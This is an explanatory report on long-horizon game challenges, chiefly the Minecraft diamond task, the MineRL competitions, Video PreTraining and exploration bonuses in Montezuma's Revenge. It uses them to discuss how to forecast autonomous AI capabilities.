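# What long-horizon game challenges teach about forecasting autonomous AI capabilities

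## The diamond task and why it was hard

Long-horizon game challenges test whether an AI system can complete a video game task made up of many dependent steps, usually with little feedback along the way. One much-studied challenge is set in Minecraft, where a player explores a randomly generated world of blocks, gathers materials and turns them into tools. In 2019 an international competition asked for programs that could learn to mine a single diamond in the game. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, reported that none of the 662 submissions obtained one. In October 2026 Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, reported that four agents running on a general-purpose Google DeepMind model had finished the whole game, which requires going far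 beyond mining a diamond to defeat a boss called the Ender Dragon.

People who forecast AI capabilities want to know what those seven years imply. Some of the abilities that worry safety researchers, such as carrying out a multi-stage cyberattack, self-replicating onto new machines or doing AI research without human help, also consist of long chains of steps with little feedback before the end. Whether the game results apply to these abilities depends on how AI systems solved the diamond task, and therefore on what made it hard.

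### From a log to a diamond

A player begins a new Minecraft world with empty hands. Holding the attack button on a tree trunk for about three seconds yields a log, which can be made into planks. Planks make sticks and a crafting table, the workbench that larger recipes require. At the table, the player makes a wooden pickaxe from planks and sticks, then uses it to collect stone, which can't be collected by hand. Stone makes a furnace and a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, the furnace smelts the ore into ingots, and ingots and sticks make an iron pickaxe. The player needs the iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, which lies deep underground, where lava and hostile creatures are common.

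The contest proposal, *NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021), divided this route into twelve milestones and assigned a reward to the first copy of each item.

| Milestone | What the player needs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A tree | 1 |
| Planks | Logs | 2 |
| Stick | Planks | 4 |
| Crafting table | Planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Planks, sticks, crafting table | 8 |
| Stone | Wooden pickaxe | 16 |
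| Furnace | Stone, crafting table | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | Stone, sticks, crafting table | 32 |
| Iron ore | Stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | Iron ore, furnace, fuel | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | Iron ingots, sticks, crafting table | 256 |
| Diamond | Iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

A perfect attempt scores 1,571 points, and one that stops at the iron pickaxe scores 547. Diamonds are two to ten times rarer than other ores. Each attempt ended when the agent died, found a diamond or had played for 15 minutes.

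A practised player can get a diamond in one short session. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, timed paid players who knew the game. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds, or about 970 consecutive mouse and keyboard actions, and stone tools after 2.3 minutes. The median time for a diamond pickaxe, one item past the diamond, was at least 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at the game's rate of 20 a second. The exact median is unknown because fewer than half of the players' 20-minute sessions produced the pickaxe. For the diamond itself, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give about 20 minutes, while Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*, give under 15 for experienced players.

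### Learning from rare rewards

The 2019 contest was about reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, called the agent, that acts in an environment, which here is the game. The agent may observe part of the environment before each action and may receive a number, called the reward, after it. It picks actions using a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

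In practice researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, so that the agent maximises

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Hafner and colleagues used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.997$, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 5% of its value and one 24,000 steps away keeps roughly $10^{-31}$. By this measure, an agent rewarded only for the diamond would gain practically nothing from chopping its first tree.

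A reward that is so rare is called a sparse reward. *Go-Explore* (2019) uses the term for cases where an agent must take precise sequences of many actions, often hundreds or more, between rewards. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a large grid with one rewarded square. An agent that moves at random on this grid will probably see a return of zero from every square and every move it tries, so it has no basis for preferring one move over another.

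Milestone rewards are the usual remedy, and a side task in the 2019 proposal gives an idea of how much extra reward can help. The agent had to walk to a spot 64 metres away, using a compass that pointed to it. In the sparse version, it earned 100 points on arrival and nothing before. In the dense version, it also gained points as it got closer and lost points as it moved away. Guss and colleagues tried DQN, a standard RL algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action. It scored 0.00 in the sparse version and 55.59 in the dense one, where people score 164. These two scores aren't directly comparable, because the dense version also rewards the approach, so an agent could collect about 55 points without ever arriving. But random movement scored below zero in the dense version, so DQN had at least learned to walk the right way there, which it had not done with sparse reward.

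Rewarding milestones has two drawbacks. Whoever writes the list of milestones must already know the route, so the list passes human knowledge to the agent. It also leaves long gaps between rewards, because the agent earns nothing for walking towards a tree or digging down to the depth where diamonds lie.

### Exploration and credit assignment

Sparse reward makes it difficult both to reach a reward at all (exploration) and to work out which earlier actions earned it (credit assignment).

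Agents commonly explore by taking a random action now and then in place of the one that currently looks best. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such methods are unlikely to find a reward in reasonable time if the path to it is long and specific. In Minecraft the trouble starts with the first item. Baker and colleagues calculate that an agent already facing a tree needs 60 consecutive attack actions to get a log. A policy that flips a coin at every step to decide whether to attack succeeds with probability

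$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 9 \times 10^{-19}.$$

At 20 flips a second, a run of 60 heads takes on average about 3.7 billion years to turn up.

The chance of pressing attack 60 times in a row depends heavily on the policy's probability of pressing it at each step. If that probability is 0.9, the chance is about 0.2%; if it is 0.99, the chance is about 55%. A slight tendency to keep doing what people do in front of trees therefore makes collecting a log routine instead of practically impossible, before the agent has received any reward. Researchers call such a tendency a prior. Without one, the agents that Baker and colleagues trained by RL from random settings earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

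Once exploration has found a reward, an agent must work out which of its actions led to it. This problem has been called credit assignment since a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, and *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts it among three classical problems that an RL agent has to solve together. In their survey, Pignatelli and colleagues separate it from exploration with a standard example in which an agent must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. Random exploration may produce the whole sequence once by luck. The agent must then learn from that episode that the key mattered and the detours did not. Many methods use closeness in time as a stand-in for cause, so they reinforce the last steps before the door even when the decisive action came much earlier. Several common algorithms struggle to learn from a handful of isolated successes, and according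 to the survey, it is an open question how many successes a method needs before it starts to improve.

*SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which describes the entry that won the 2020 contest, points out that a wooden pickaxe in the diamond task takes at least three logs, but only the first log earns a reward. Each log gives four planks, and the table, sticks and pickaxe head use nine. The second and third logs lead to a reward only later, when the agent makes the pickaxe, and an agent that has learned to stop chopping after its first reward will never get that far. Stone and iron pose the same problem, since a furnace takes eight blocks of stone and an iron pickaxe takes three ingots.

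Another side task from 2019 suggests that the second difficulty can persist even when the first is mild. Guss and colleagues put agents in a forest with an iron axe and gave them one point per unit of wood, up to 64. Acting at random scored 3.81 points on average, so rewards were within reach. Over their best hundred consecutive episodes, DQN averaged 3.73 and A2C, another standard algorithm, averaged 2.61. In their proposal, Guss and colleagues hypothesized that the cause was long-horizon credit assignment. For example, an agent that drowns spends many steps in the water after the step that doomed it. Short training could also explain the scores, so the comparison is only suggestive.

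### The arithmetic of a chain

Even an agent that has learned every step can fail at the whole. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent. Then

$$P(\text{whole task}) = p^n.$$

If each of the twelve milestones has a success probability of $p = 0.50$, about 0.02% of attempts produce a diamond, or one in 4,096. At $p = 0.90$ the figure is 28%, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 89%. An observer who counted only diamonds would see almost nothing while the steps improved from 50% towards 90%, and then a steep rise. Forecasters therefore cannot tell from a record of zero successes alone whether a system is close to the goal or far from it.

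The formula is a useful guide to intuition but a poor model of any real run, partly because steps differ in difficulty. When Baker and colleagues gave human players ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, 57% of the attempts got as far as an iron pickaxe and 15% reached a diamond. Players need an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, so only about a quarter of the attempts that produced one reached a diamond before time ran out, and this one step of the twelve accounted for much of the failure.

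Retries also break the assumption. If the agent can retry a failed step once, and the second try is independent of the first, a step that works 90% of the time on a single try will succeed $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the time. The chance of completing all twelve steps then rises from 28% to 89% with no gain in skill. Rules about failure can therefore matter as much as ability. Death ended the attempt in the 2019 contest, but players in the 2026 run came back to life and carried on, and the four of them died 605 times on the way to the dragon.

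Correlated failures can raise or lower the success rate. Suppose a system gets every step right in 90% of worlds and every step wrong in the other 10%. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time, as before, but the whole task now succeeds 90% of the time instead of 28%. However, retrying doesn't help in the bad worlds, because an agent that has never understood how a furnace works will fail on its tenth attempt much as it did on its first.

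Training is also hard because agents practise the late steps least. Scheller and colleagues used RL to further train policies that had first learned from human play. The agents got better at the early items and worse at the late ones, because most updates came from the start of the chain and overwrote what the policies had learned about its end.

### Four ways to change the problem

Researchers have got around these difficulties in several ways, and four terms recur in the record.

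Demonstrations are recordings of people doing the task. The 2019 organisers supplied over 60 million recorded moments of play, each with the screen image and the player's action, though Mao and colleagues count only 211 complete recordings of the diamond task itself. A model can learn from such data by behavioural cloning, which means predicting what a person would do next from what they have seen. Ordinary gameplay videos are far more plentiful but don't record which keys the player pressed.

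A world model learns to predict what will happen after an action, so that an agent can practise on predictions and needs to play the real game less. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats it as an optional part of reinforcement learning; agents without one learn from trial and error alone. In Hafner and colleagues' system, the world model predicts outcomes, a second network estimates how valuable each outcome is, and a third chooses the actions.

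Pretraining means training on a large, broad dataset before any training on the task itself. The data may be videos of the game or, for a language model, general text that includes a lot about Minecraft. Either way, the agent starts with some knowledge of the game, so its first attempts are not random.

An agent's interface determines what it perceives and how it acts. Baker and colleagues' agents used the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, even dragging items across the crafting menu. The 2019 contest gave agents a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of what they carried, and reduced crafting to a single action. The 2026 agents saw no image. They wrote short programs for Mineflayer, a software library that controls a Minecraft character, and read the text it returned. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, long enough for a player at the keyboard to take about 670 actions. The choice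 of interface can shorten the chain of actions by orders of magnitude before any learning starts.

### What "solved" leaves open

Each of these choices changes the task, so readers learn little from hearing that an AI system has "solved" a game unless they also know the answers to four questions.

The task's difficulty also depends on the interface through which the agent plays. Needing sixty presses to break a log is a problem only for an agent that must hold the button down step by step. Hafner and colleagues followed earlier work in changing the rule for breaking blocks, because a policy with some randomness has difficulty keeping a key pressed. Mineflayer goes further and reports the exact position of nearby blocks, including those behind solid rock. Faldor and colleagues state that playing from pixels with a mouse and keyboard remains much harder.

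Hafner and colleagues' agents learned without any data from human play. The Gemini agents had not been trained for this run, but their model had learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. The two results are not interchangeable, because the first is evidence about learning from scratch and the second is evidence about acting on existing knowledge for more than a day.

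Hafner and colleagues describe their diamond task as having sparse rewards. By the usual standards it did, but their agents still earned a point for each of the twelve milestones, so they did not have to discover for themselves that furnaces matter. The 2026 agents received no milestone rewards during the run, only a paragraph naming the goal.

An agent that has succeeded at a task once may still fail at it most of the time. All of the agents that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found at least one diamond during training, but at the end of training they found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. The dragon was defeated in a single run, the first that Faldor and colleagues launched, and one success in one attempt is compatible with a wide range of underlying success rates.

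## Training with human play: the MineRL competitions and Video PreTraining

The 2019 diamond contest was the first of three annual MineRL competitions, which all set the same task and gave the same milestone rewards. The organisers wanted methods that learn from little practice, so they capped how long each entry could play the game. No entry found a diamond in any of the three years. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent that found one in almost 20% of its attempts, even though it had to use a mouse and keyboard as people do. They gave it far more human play to learn from and far more practice than the MineRL entries had. Comparing the two efforts helps to show how much of the difficulty came from the task itself and how much from the competition's rules.

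### A fixed budget

In the final round, teams submitted training code instead of trained agents. The organisers deleted large files from the code to prevent teams from including pretrained networks, then trained each entry on their own machines. Each entry could take 8 million steps in the game, about 111 hours of play or 444 full 15-minute attempts, and could also learn from recordings of human play that the organisers supplied. Milani and colleagues allowed six days for each training run in 2019. In 2020 and 2021, the limit was four days on a single graphics processor (GPU).

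The organisers also wanted methods that would work beyond Minecraft. For the 2019 final they changed the game's textures and altered the actions, but teams still put a lot of effort into trimming and combining actions by hand. The 2020 rules therefore banned hand-written actions, such as walking forward for two seconds, and bonus rewards for approaching tree-like objects (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). The organisers also used a neural network to translate every action and inventory reading into 64 numbers that people could not interpret, so teams could no longer write rules such as "if you have planks, make sticks" (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021, *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*).

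The 2020 rules let teams start from publicly available pretrained models only if those models had not been trained on Minecraft data. This restriction is directly relevant to OpenAI's later work on Video PreTraining.

### How far the best teams got

A team's score was its average reward per attempt. An attempt that ends with the first block of stone earns 35 points, one that adds a furnace and a stone pickaxe earns 99, and one that reaches the iron pickaxe earns 547. Because late items are worth so much, a single iron pickaxe in 100 attempts adds more than five points to the average.

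| Contest | Best score | Winning method | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.61 | Hierarchy, RL with human recordings | None |
| 2020 | 39.55 | Hierarchy, imitation and RL | None |
| 2021, research track | 76.97 | Hierarchy, imitation and RL | None |
| 2021, open track | 645.55 | RL with hand-designed actions and rewards | 21 in 100 attempts |

The top four teams of 2019 all used a hierarchy, with separate policies for sub-tasks such as getting wood or stone and a controller that selects which policy acts. The winner came within an item or two of the diamond at least once.

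Human recordings also mattered a lot in 2019. Seven of the top nine teams used them, and the two that relied on RL alone finished eighth and ninth, with 8.25 and 7.87 points. The runner-up scored 42.41 with a hierarchical agent trained only on recordings.

Those teams differed in many ways besides their use of recordings. The baselines that the company Preferred Networks built for the 2020 contest allow a fairer comparison, because one group built them all and they faced the same conditions. Two RL algorithms without human data averaged 0.42 and 0.11 points, while two that also learned from recordings averaged 2.94 and 2.39. The scores with recordings were more than five times as high, but still below the three points that an agent earns for obtaining a log and planks.

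The scrambled controls of 2020 made the contest harder, and the top score fell. The organisers first announced a winner with 72.51 points but later disqualified that team for breaking the rules, which left Mao and colleagues in first place with 39.55. Their system divided each attempt into stages according to the reward collected so far, used whichever learning algorithm worked best at each stage, and trained another policy to switch between stages. To cope with the scrambling, several teams sorted the recorded human actions into clusters and had their agents choose among the clusters. One team used 150 clusters and found that with fewer, some rare but important actions disappeared.

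In 2021 a team called X3 raised the record under these rules to 76.97, again with a hierarchy that combined imitation and RL. The third-placed team took GPT-2, a language model pretrained on text, and trained it further to predict the actions of human players. The model learned faster and scored higher than similar networks that started from random weights. This was an early hint that pretraining on unrelated data can help, although the final score was only 14.35.

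*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the trouble to the wooden pickaxe, where the restricted agents' success rate dropped sharply. To make one, the agent has to place its crafting table, look at it and choose the right crafting action. It needs to do this only once per attempt, so it gets very few examples to learn from. With about 450 full attempts for practice, it may almost never succeed.

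### Diamonds outside the contests

While the contests were running, other researchers used the same task to test new ways of learning from flawed or scarce recordings. Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020), in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, retrained the 2019 winning method to compare it with their own. They set no limit on time or steps because they couldn't recreate the contest's restrictions. In 1,000 attempts, the retrained winner made an iron pickaxe 12 times and never found a diamond. It scored 57.70 on average, slightly below its 61.61 in the contest. At least for that method, the contest's cap on practice doesn't seem to have limited the score.

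Their own method, ForgER, changes how an agent uses human recordings. Many RL agents keep a store of past experience and train on samples from it. ForgER keeps one store for human play and another for its own, and in attempt number $k$ it draws the share

$$\min(1,\; k/d)$$

of its samples from its own play, so that human data has faded out by attempt $d$. Recordings help an agent that knows nothing, but they can hold back one that already plays fairly well. The people made mistakes, and their continuous mouse movements translate poorly into the agent's short list of actions. ForgER also extracts its sub-goals from the recordings, by noting the order in which items appear in a player's inventory.

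Using a chain of sub-goals that the researchers had adjusted by hand, ForgER found one diamond in 1,000 attempts. One success in 1,000 is compatible with a true success rate between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180, so the diamond is weak evidence that ForgER was better than the retrained winner. The iron pickaxes are much stronger evidence, because ForgER made 83 and the retrained winner made 12. Of ForgER's 1,000 attempts, 751 reached a stone pickaxe, 231 reached iron ore, 98 reached an iron ingot and 83 reached an iron pickaxe, but only one of those 83 went on to a diamond.

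Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020), in *Align-RUDDER*, went after credit assignment instead. Biologists compare related proteins by lining up their sequences and looking for the stretches they share. Align-RUDDER does the same with a few successful recordings, after turning each one into a sequence of events, such as obtaining an item. Events that recur in the same order probably matter, so the agent earns a reward whenever its latest step makes its own history match the shared pattern better:

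$$R_{t+1} = C\,\bigl(S(\tau_t) - S(\tau_{t-1})\bigr).$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the sequence of events up to time $t$, $S$ is a score for how well that sequence lines up with the recordings, and $C$ is a scaling constant. The formula moves reward from the end of the task to the steps that led there. In a toy task where an agent must collect a key and then open a chest, Align-RUDDER identified the decisive events 96% of the time on average. An earlier version of the method, which used a neural network instead of alignment, identified them 46% of the time with the same two to ten examples.

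In Minecraft, Align-RUDDER mined a diamond, "though not frequently". Baker and colleagues put the success rate of both methods at about 0.1% in 15 minutes and note that both used simplified actions.

### The track that allowed any solution

In 2021 the MineRL organisers added a beginners' track whose only restriction was that teams couldn't modify the game itself. Teams could train for as long as they liked on any hardware, write parts of the behaviour by hand and use the original, readable controls.

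Two teams entered both tracks, and their scores show how much the rules mattered. WinOrGoHome scored 22.97 with the restrictions and 645.55 without them, and X3 scored 76.97 and 442.38. Kanervisto and colleagues report that WinOrGoHome designed 20 useful actions, blocked some of them in situations where they made no sense, and wrote more detailed rewards. Its agent then trained on 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the restricted track's limit. The game ran at no more than 300 steps a second, so a single copy would have needed over three months to generate that many frames. The agent found 21 diamonds in 100 attempts.

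X3 instead wrote fixed rules for every stage except chopping trees, which its agent learned by imitation. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of attempts and found a diamond in 10%. Using learning only for tree chopping makes sense, since crafting takes a single if-then rule once the agent has the materials, whereas it is hard to write a program that spots a tree in an image and walks to it. Hand-written programs also beat learning agents in a contest based on the dungeon game NetHack.

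WinOrGoHome changed its actions, rewards and amount of practice all at once, so we can't tell from its result which change mattered most. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues, 2021) gives a partial answer through a small experiment. The experiment started with DQN, the algorithm that had failed the sparse navigation task in 2019, and added help in stages.

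| Agent | Mean score | Best single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.8 | 35 |
| With extra rewards and one policy per item | 4.5 | 99 |
| With scripted crafting as well | 33.5 | 547 |

Each mean covers five training runs. Extra rewards and a hierarchy barely changed the average, while scripted crafting multiplied it by seven and allowed at least one attempt to reach an iron pickaxe. The researchers didn't test scripted crafting alone, so it may depend on the other two changes. Even so, the result is consistent with the drop the contest organisers saw at the wooden pickaxe.

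### How to read three years without a diamond

Finding no diamonds in 100 attempts rules out only success rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the best restricted agents had average milestone scores between 40 and 77 points, so most of their attempts must have ended well before the iron pickaxe. Their true diamond rate was therefore probably close to zero.

WinOrGoHome trained its agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm published in 2017, and based its network on a design from 2018. Both existed before the first contest, so the 662 failed submissions don't show that the learning algorithms of the time couldn't do the task. A well-funded team could in principle have got diamonds in 2019 by designing actions and rewards by hand and practising for billions of frames, but the rules were designed to prevent that. A forecaster who used the failed submissions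 to measure what AI could do would also have been measuring the contest's restrictions.

The failures show only that hundreds of people did not find a way to train an agent to do the task with about 60 million recorded moments of human play and 8 million steps of practice. The successes of 2021 came from building human knowledge into the actions and rewards. A year later, OpenAI tried to get more of that knowledge from human play.

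### Video PreTraining

Video PreTraining (VPT) is a method for learning from gameplay videos that don't show which keys the player pressed. It is now a historical result. Hafner and colleagues' agents have since found diamonds without any human play, their successor Dreamer 4 has learned to find them from recordings without practising in the game, and the Gemini agents have finished the game. VPT remains useful because Baker and colleagues removed its components one at a time and reported the effects.

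The first step was to recover the missing key presses. OpenAI paid people $20 an hour to play Minecraft while a program recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse. The researchers used up to 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action taken at each moment in a stretch of video. The best model got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement on recordings it had not trained on.

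This is a much easier problem than deciding what to do next, because the model sees the frames both before and after each action. If the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left. Predicting that swing in advance would require guessing what the player wanted. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a model trained to predict the next action from the past alone. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly as good as the full set.

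The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web and kept about 70,000. They dropped segments that showed other game modes or clutter such as channel logos or the player's face. The inverse dynamics model labelled every remaining frame with an action.

With labels in place, the researchers could use ordinary behavioural cloning. They trained a policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the network, to solve

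$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T).$$

Each $o$ is a video frame, and $a_t$ is the action that the inverse dynamics model inferred at time $t$. The sum gets smaller as the policy gives higher probability to the actions the player apparently took. The inverse dynamics model uses the whole clip up to frame $T$, but the policy uses only the frames up to $t$, because an agent in the middle of a game has no access to future frames.

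The largest network had half a billion weights and took nine days to train on 720 GPUs. That is 6,480 GPU-days, compared with four for a MineRL entry in 2020 or 2021, although the GPUs were of different types. The paid players did nothing in 35% of frames, and early versions of the imitation policy exaggerated this, often standing still more than 95% of the time. The researchers fixed this by removing idle frames from the data.

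The resulting model, called the foundation model, could chop trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. It still played poorly, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, while the paid players made 5.44.

The researchers then trained the model further, or fine-tuned it, on about 3,000 hours of video from the start of new games. They found these clips by searching the video descriptions for phrases such as "new world" or "episode 1" and keeping the first five minutes. The fine-tuned model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and collected 4.3 times as many logs, but it showed no new skills. The clips were already part of the 70,000 hours, so fine-tuning gave the model no new information about the game and only shifted it towards what people do in their first few minutes.

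### Practice without forgetting

The last stage was reinforcement learning. The agent had ten minutes per attempt to make a diamond pickaxe and earned rewards along the way. Unlike the MineRL agents, it also earned rewards for bulk materials, including up to eight logs, 11 blocks of stone and three iron ingots. This solved the problem of agents that stopped chopping after their first log. Pursuing one reward could still make the next harder to earn. The fastest way to get stone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needs a crafting table to make the stone pickaxe, which earns the next reward.

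Training took about six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 processor cores that mostly ran copies of the game. The agent made about 1.4 million attempts totaling 16.8 billion frames, which is about 27 years of continuous play and 2,100 times the MineRL budget. To save computing power, the researchers used a network of 248 million weights, about half the size of the one trained on 720 GPUs.

They expected trouble from catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills while it learns new ones. The agents of Scheller and colleagues had this problem in 2019. Forgetting is especially harmful in a long chain of tasks. The foundation model's training videos showed people smelting iron, so it may have had some latent ability to do so, but that ability earns no reward until the agent reaches a furnace with iron ore. By then, hours of practice at chopping wood may have overwritten it.

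To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained policy:

$$L = \rho \,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pt}}, \pi_\theta).$$

The term KL, for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives every action the same probability as the frozen pretrained policy, $\pi_{\text{pt}}$. The weight $\rho$ started at 0.2 and shrank slightly after each of about 4,000 training rounds, ending at roughly 0.03. The agent therefore stayed close to human habits at first and could depart further from them later.

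The penalty also changes how the agent explores. RL researchers often give agents a small bonus for acting randomly, so that they keep trying new things. When a VPT agent hasn't learned which action is best, it instead does what a person would probably do, which is far more likely than random actions to make progress on this task.

### What each ingredient added

Baker and colleagues compared four versions of the RL stage.

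| Starting point | Drift penalty | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | None | Occasional sticks, no reliable logs |
| Foundation model | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces, no iron ingots |
| Early-game model | None | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
| Early-game model | Yes | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts |

The agent that started from random settings learned little more than that breaking leaves sometimes yields a stick. So with the mouse-and-keyboard interface, a training budget thousands of times larger than MineRL's helped little without a prior from human play.

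Starting from the foundation model, the agent learned the chain as far as iron ore and furnaces, then stalled at smelting. Baker and colleagues think the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt an ingot, even with the materials in hand, for RL to find the reward. Fine-tuning on early-game video got the agent past that point. The model had already trained on those clips, so fine-tuning on them probably made some useful behaviour common enough for RL to reinforce. A pretrained model can apparently have a skill but use it too rarely for RL to build on it.

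Without the drift penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 attempts. It mastered only the four items that the early-game model could already make before RL. We would expect this if practicing those four had erased the skills needed for the fifth.

This was close to a controlled experiment, but each version had only one training run, so luck could account for some of the differences. The version without a penalty also used a lower learning rate, meaning its weights changed less with each update. At the standard rate, that agent didn't even learn to collect logs, so the researchers tried five rates and chose the best one. The comparison is therefore between two tuned systems, and the learning rate is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between them. The size of the smaller effects is less certain.

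### The agent and the people, step by step

The full version of the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, found a diamond in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Paid players with the same goal and the same ten minutes managed 57%, 15% and 12%. Baker and colleagues describe the agent as human-level at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds. The agent was stronger than the players at reaching an iron pickaxe, and both went on to find a diamond in about a quarter of the attempts that got that far. It was much weaker at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe in about one in eight of the attempts that found a diamond, compared with about four in five for the players.

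| Step | VPT agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond, given an iron pickaxe | Just under 25% | 26% |
| Diamond pickaxe, given a diamond | About 13% | 80% |

The agent led because it did better in the early part of the chain. Once they had an iron pickaxe, the agent and people were about equally likely to find a diamond. The agent then fell far behind at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe. If it had matched people's 80% success rate at that step, it would have made the pickaxe in about 16% of attempts and beaten them overall.

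The last step takes time because the pickaxe requires three diamonds, two sticks and a crafting table, so an agent that finds its first diamond after nine and a half minutes has little chance of finishing. The figure for people may also overstate their advantage, since those who had a diamond within ten minutes were probably the fastest and most skilled of the group, while every attempt by the agent came from the same policy. Still, the gap between 13% and 80% is large, and it occurs at the step the agent had practised least. Even at the end of training, only a fifth of its attempts reached this step.

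The Video PreTraining agent was about 200 times as likely to find a diamond as ForgER or Align-RUDDER, with less time per attempt and a harder interface. It also had far more recorded play and computing power, so the ratio reflects those advantages as well as the method. WinOrGoHome's agent found diamonds in 21% of its attempts without pretraining on video, although it had five more minutes per attempt and a much easier set of actions. The two agents reached about the same diamond rate in very different ways. WinOrGoHome wrote its knowledge of Minecraft into the interface and the rewards, while the Video PreTraining agent learned most of what it knew from 70,000 hours of video.

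### More data, and misleading early measurements

Baker and colleagues also trained foundation models on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours of play. Only models trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. After fine-tuning on 420 hours of paid players building houses, only the model trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. These skills may have appeared because the models had enough data, but the models also differed in size and data source. The model with the most data had half a billion weights, while the others had 71 million. Models trained on up to 1,000 hours learned from the paid players' recordings, and those trained on more learned from web video.

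For forecasters, a more useful finding may be that tests of the foundation model were a poor guide to how well it would perform after further training. Its performance in the game levelled off about a third of the way through pretraining, but when the researchers fine-tuned copies saved at different points, those saved later kept doing better.

The effect of network size was similarly surprising. Straight after pretraining, the smallest of three networks played best and was the only one to make any wooden tools. After fine-tuning on house-building, the order reversed and the largest network played best. The researchers suspect that the larger networks had fitted too closely to the look of web videos, and that a little training on footage from the test version of the game could correct this.

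Something similar happened during RL. In preliminary experiments, an agent that had first learned from the house-building recordings stayed ahead of one that had first learned from early-game video until about 800,000 attempts. The early-game agent then overtook it and began to show signs of smelting iron.

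## Training by exploration and with learned world models

The Video PreTraining agent got through the early steps of the diamond task by copying people. Other researchers tried to use little or no human play, either by improving how agents explore or by training them inside a learned model of the game. Both approaches beat games that earlier agents had failed to beat. But the researchers allowed widely different amounts of outside help, which accounts for much of the spread in their scores.

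### Montezuma's Revenge

Before Minecraft, Montezuma's Revenge was a standard test of learning from sparse rewards. In this Atari game, the player explores a series of chambers, collecting keys and treasure and avoiding traps and enemies. To reach the first key, the player must go down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. Later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

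One way to help an agent explore is to pay it a bonus for seeing something new. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, added such a bonus $i_t$ to the game's own reward $e_t$:

$$r_t = e_t + i_t, \qquad i_t \propto \lVert \hat f(x_t) - f(x_t) \rVert^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is the current screen and $f$ is a neural network with fixed random weights. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to copy the output of $f$ on the screens the agent has visited. Its error is usually lower on familiar screens than on unfamiliar ones, so the error is a rough measure of novelty.

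Earlier bonuses often rewarded an agent for failing to predict the next screen, which goes wrong if the game is partly random. Burda and colleagues tested one such bonus in a version of the game with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action. The agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step would cross the boundary, so the bonus never ran out. The agent averaged only 400 points. Random network distillation avoids this problem because the correct output for each screen is fixed.

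Agents trained with the new bonus averaged 8,152 points after nearly two billion frames, compared with 2,497 for agents trained with plain PPO and 4,753 for an average human player. Agents that pursued only the bonus, with no access to the game's score, consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level.

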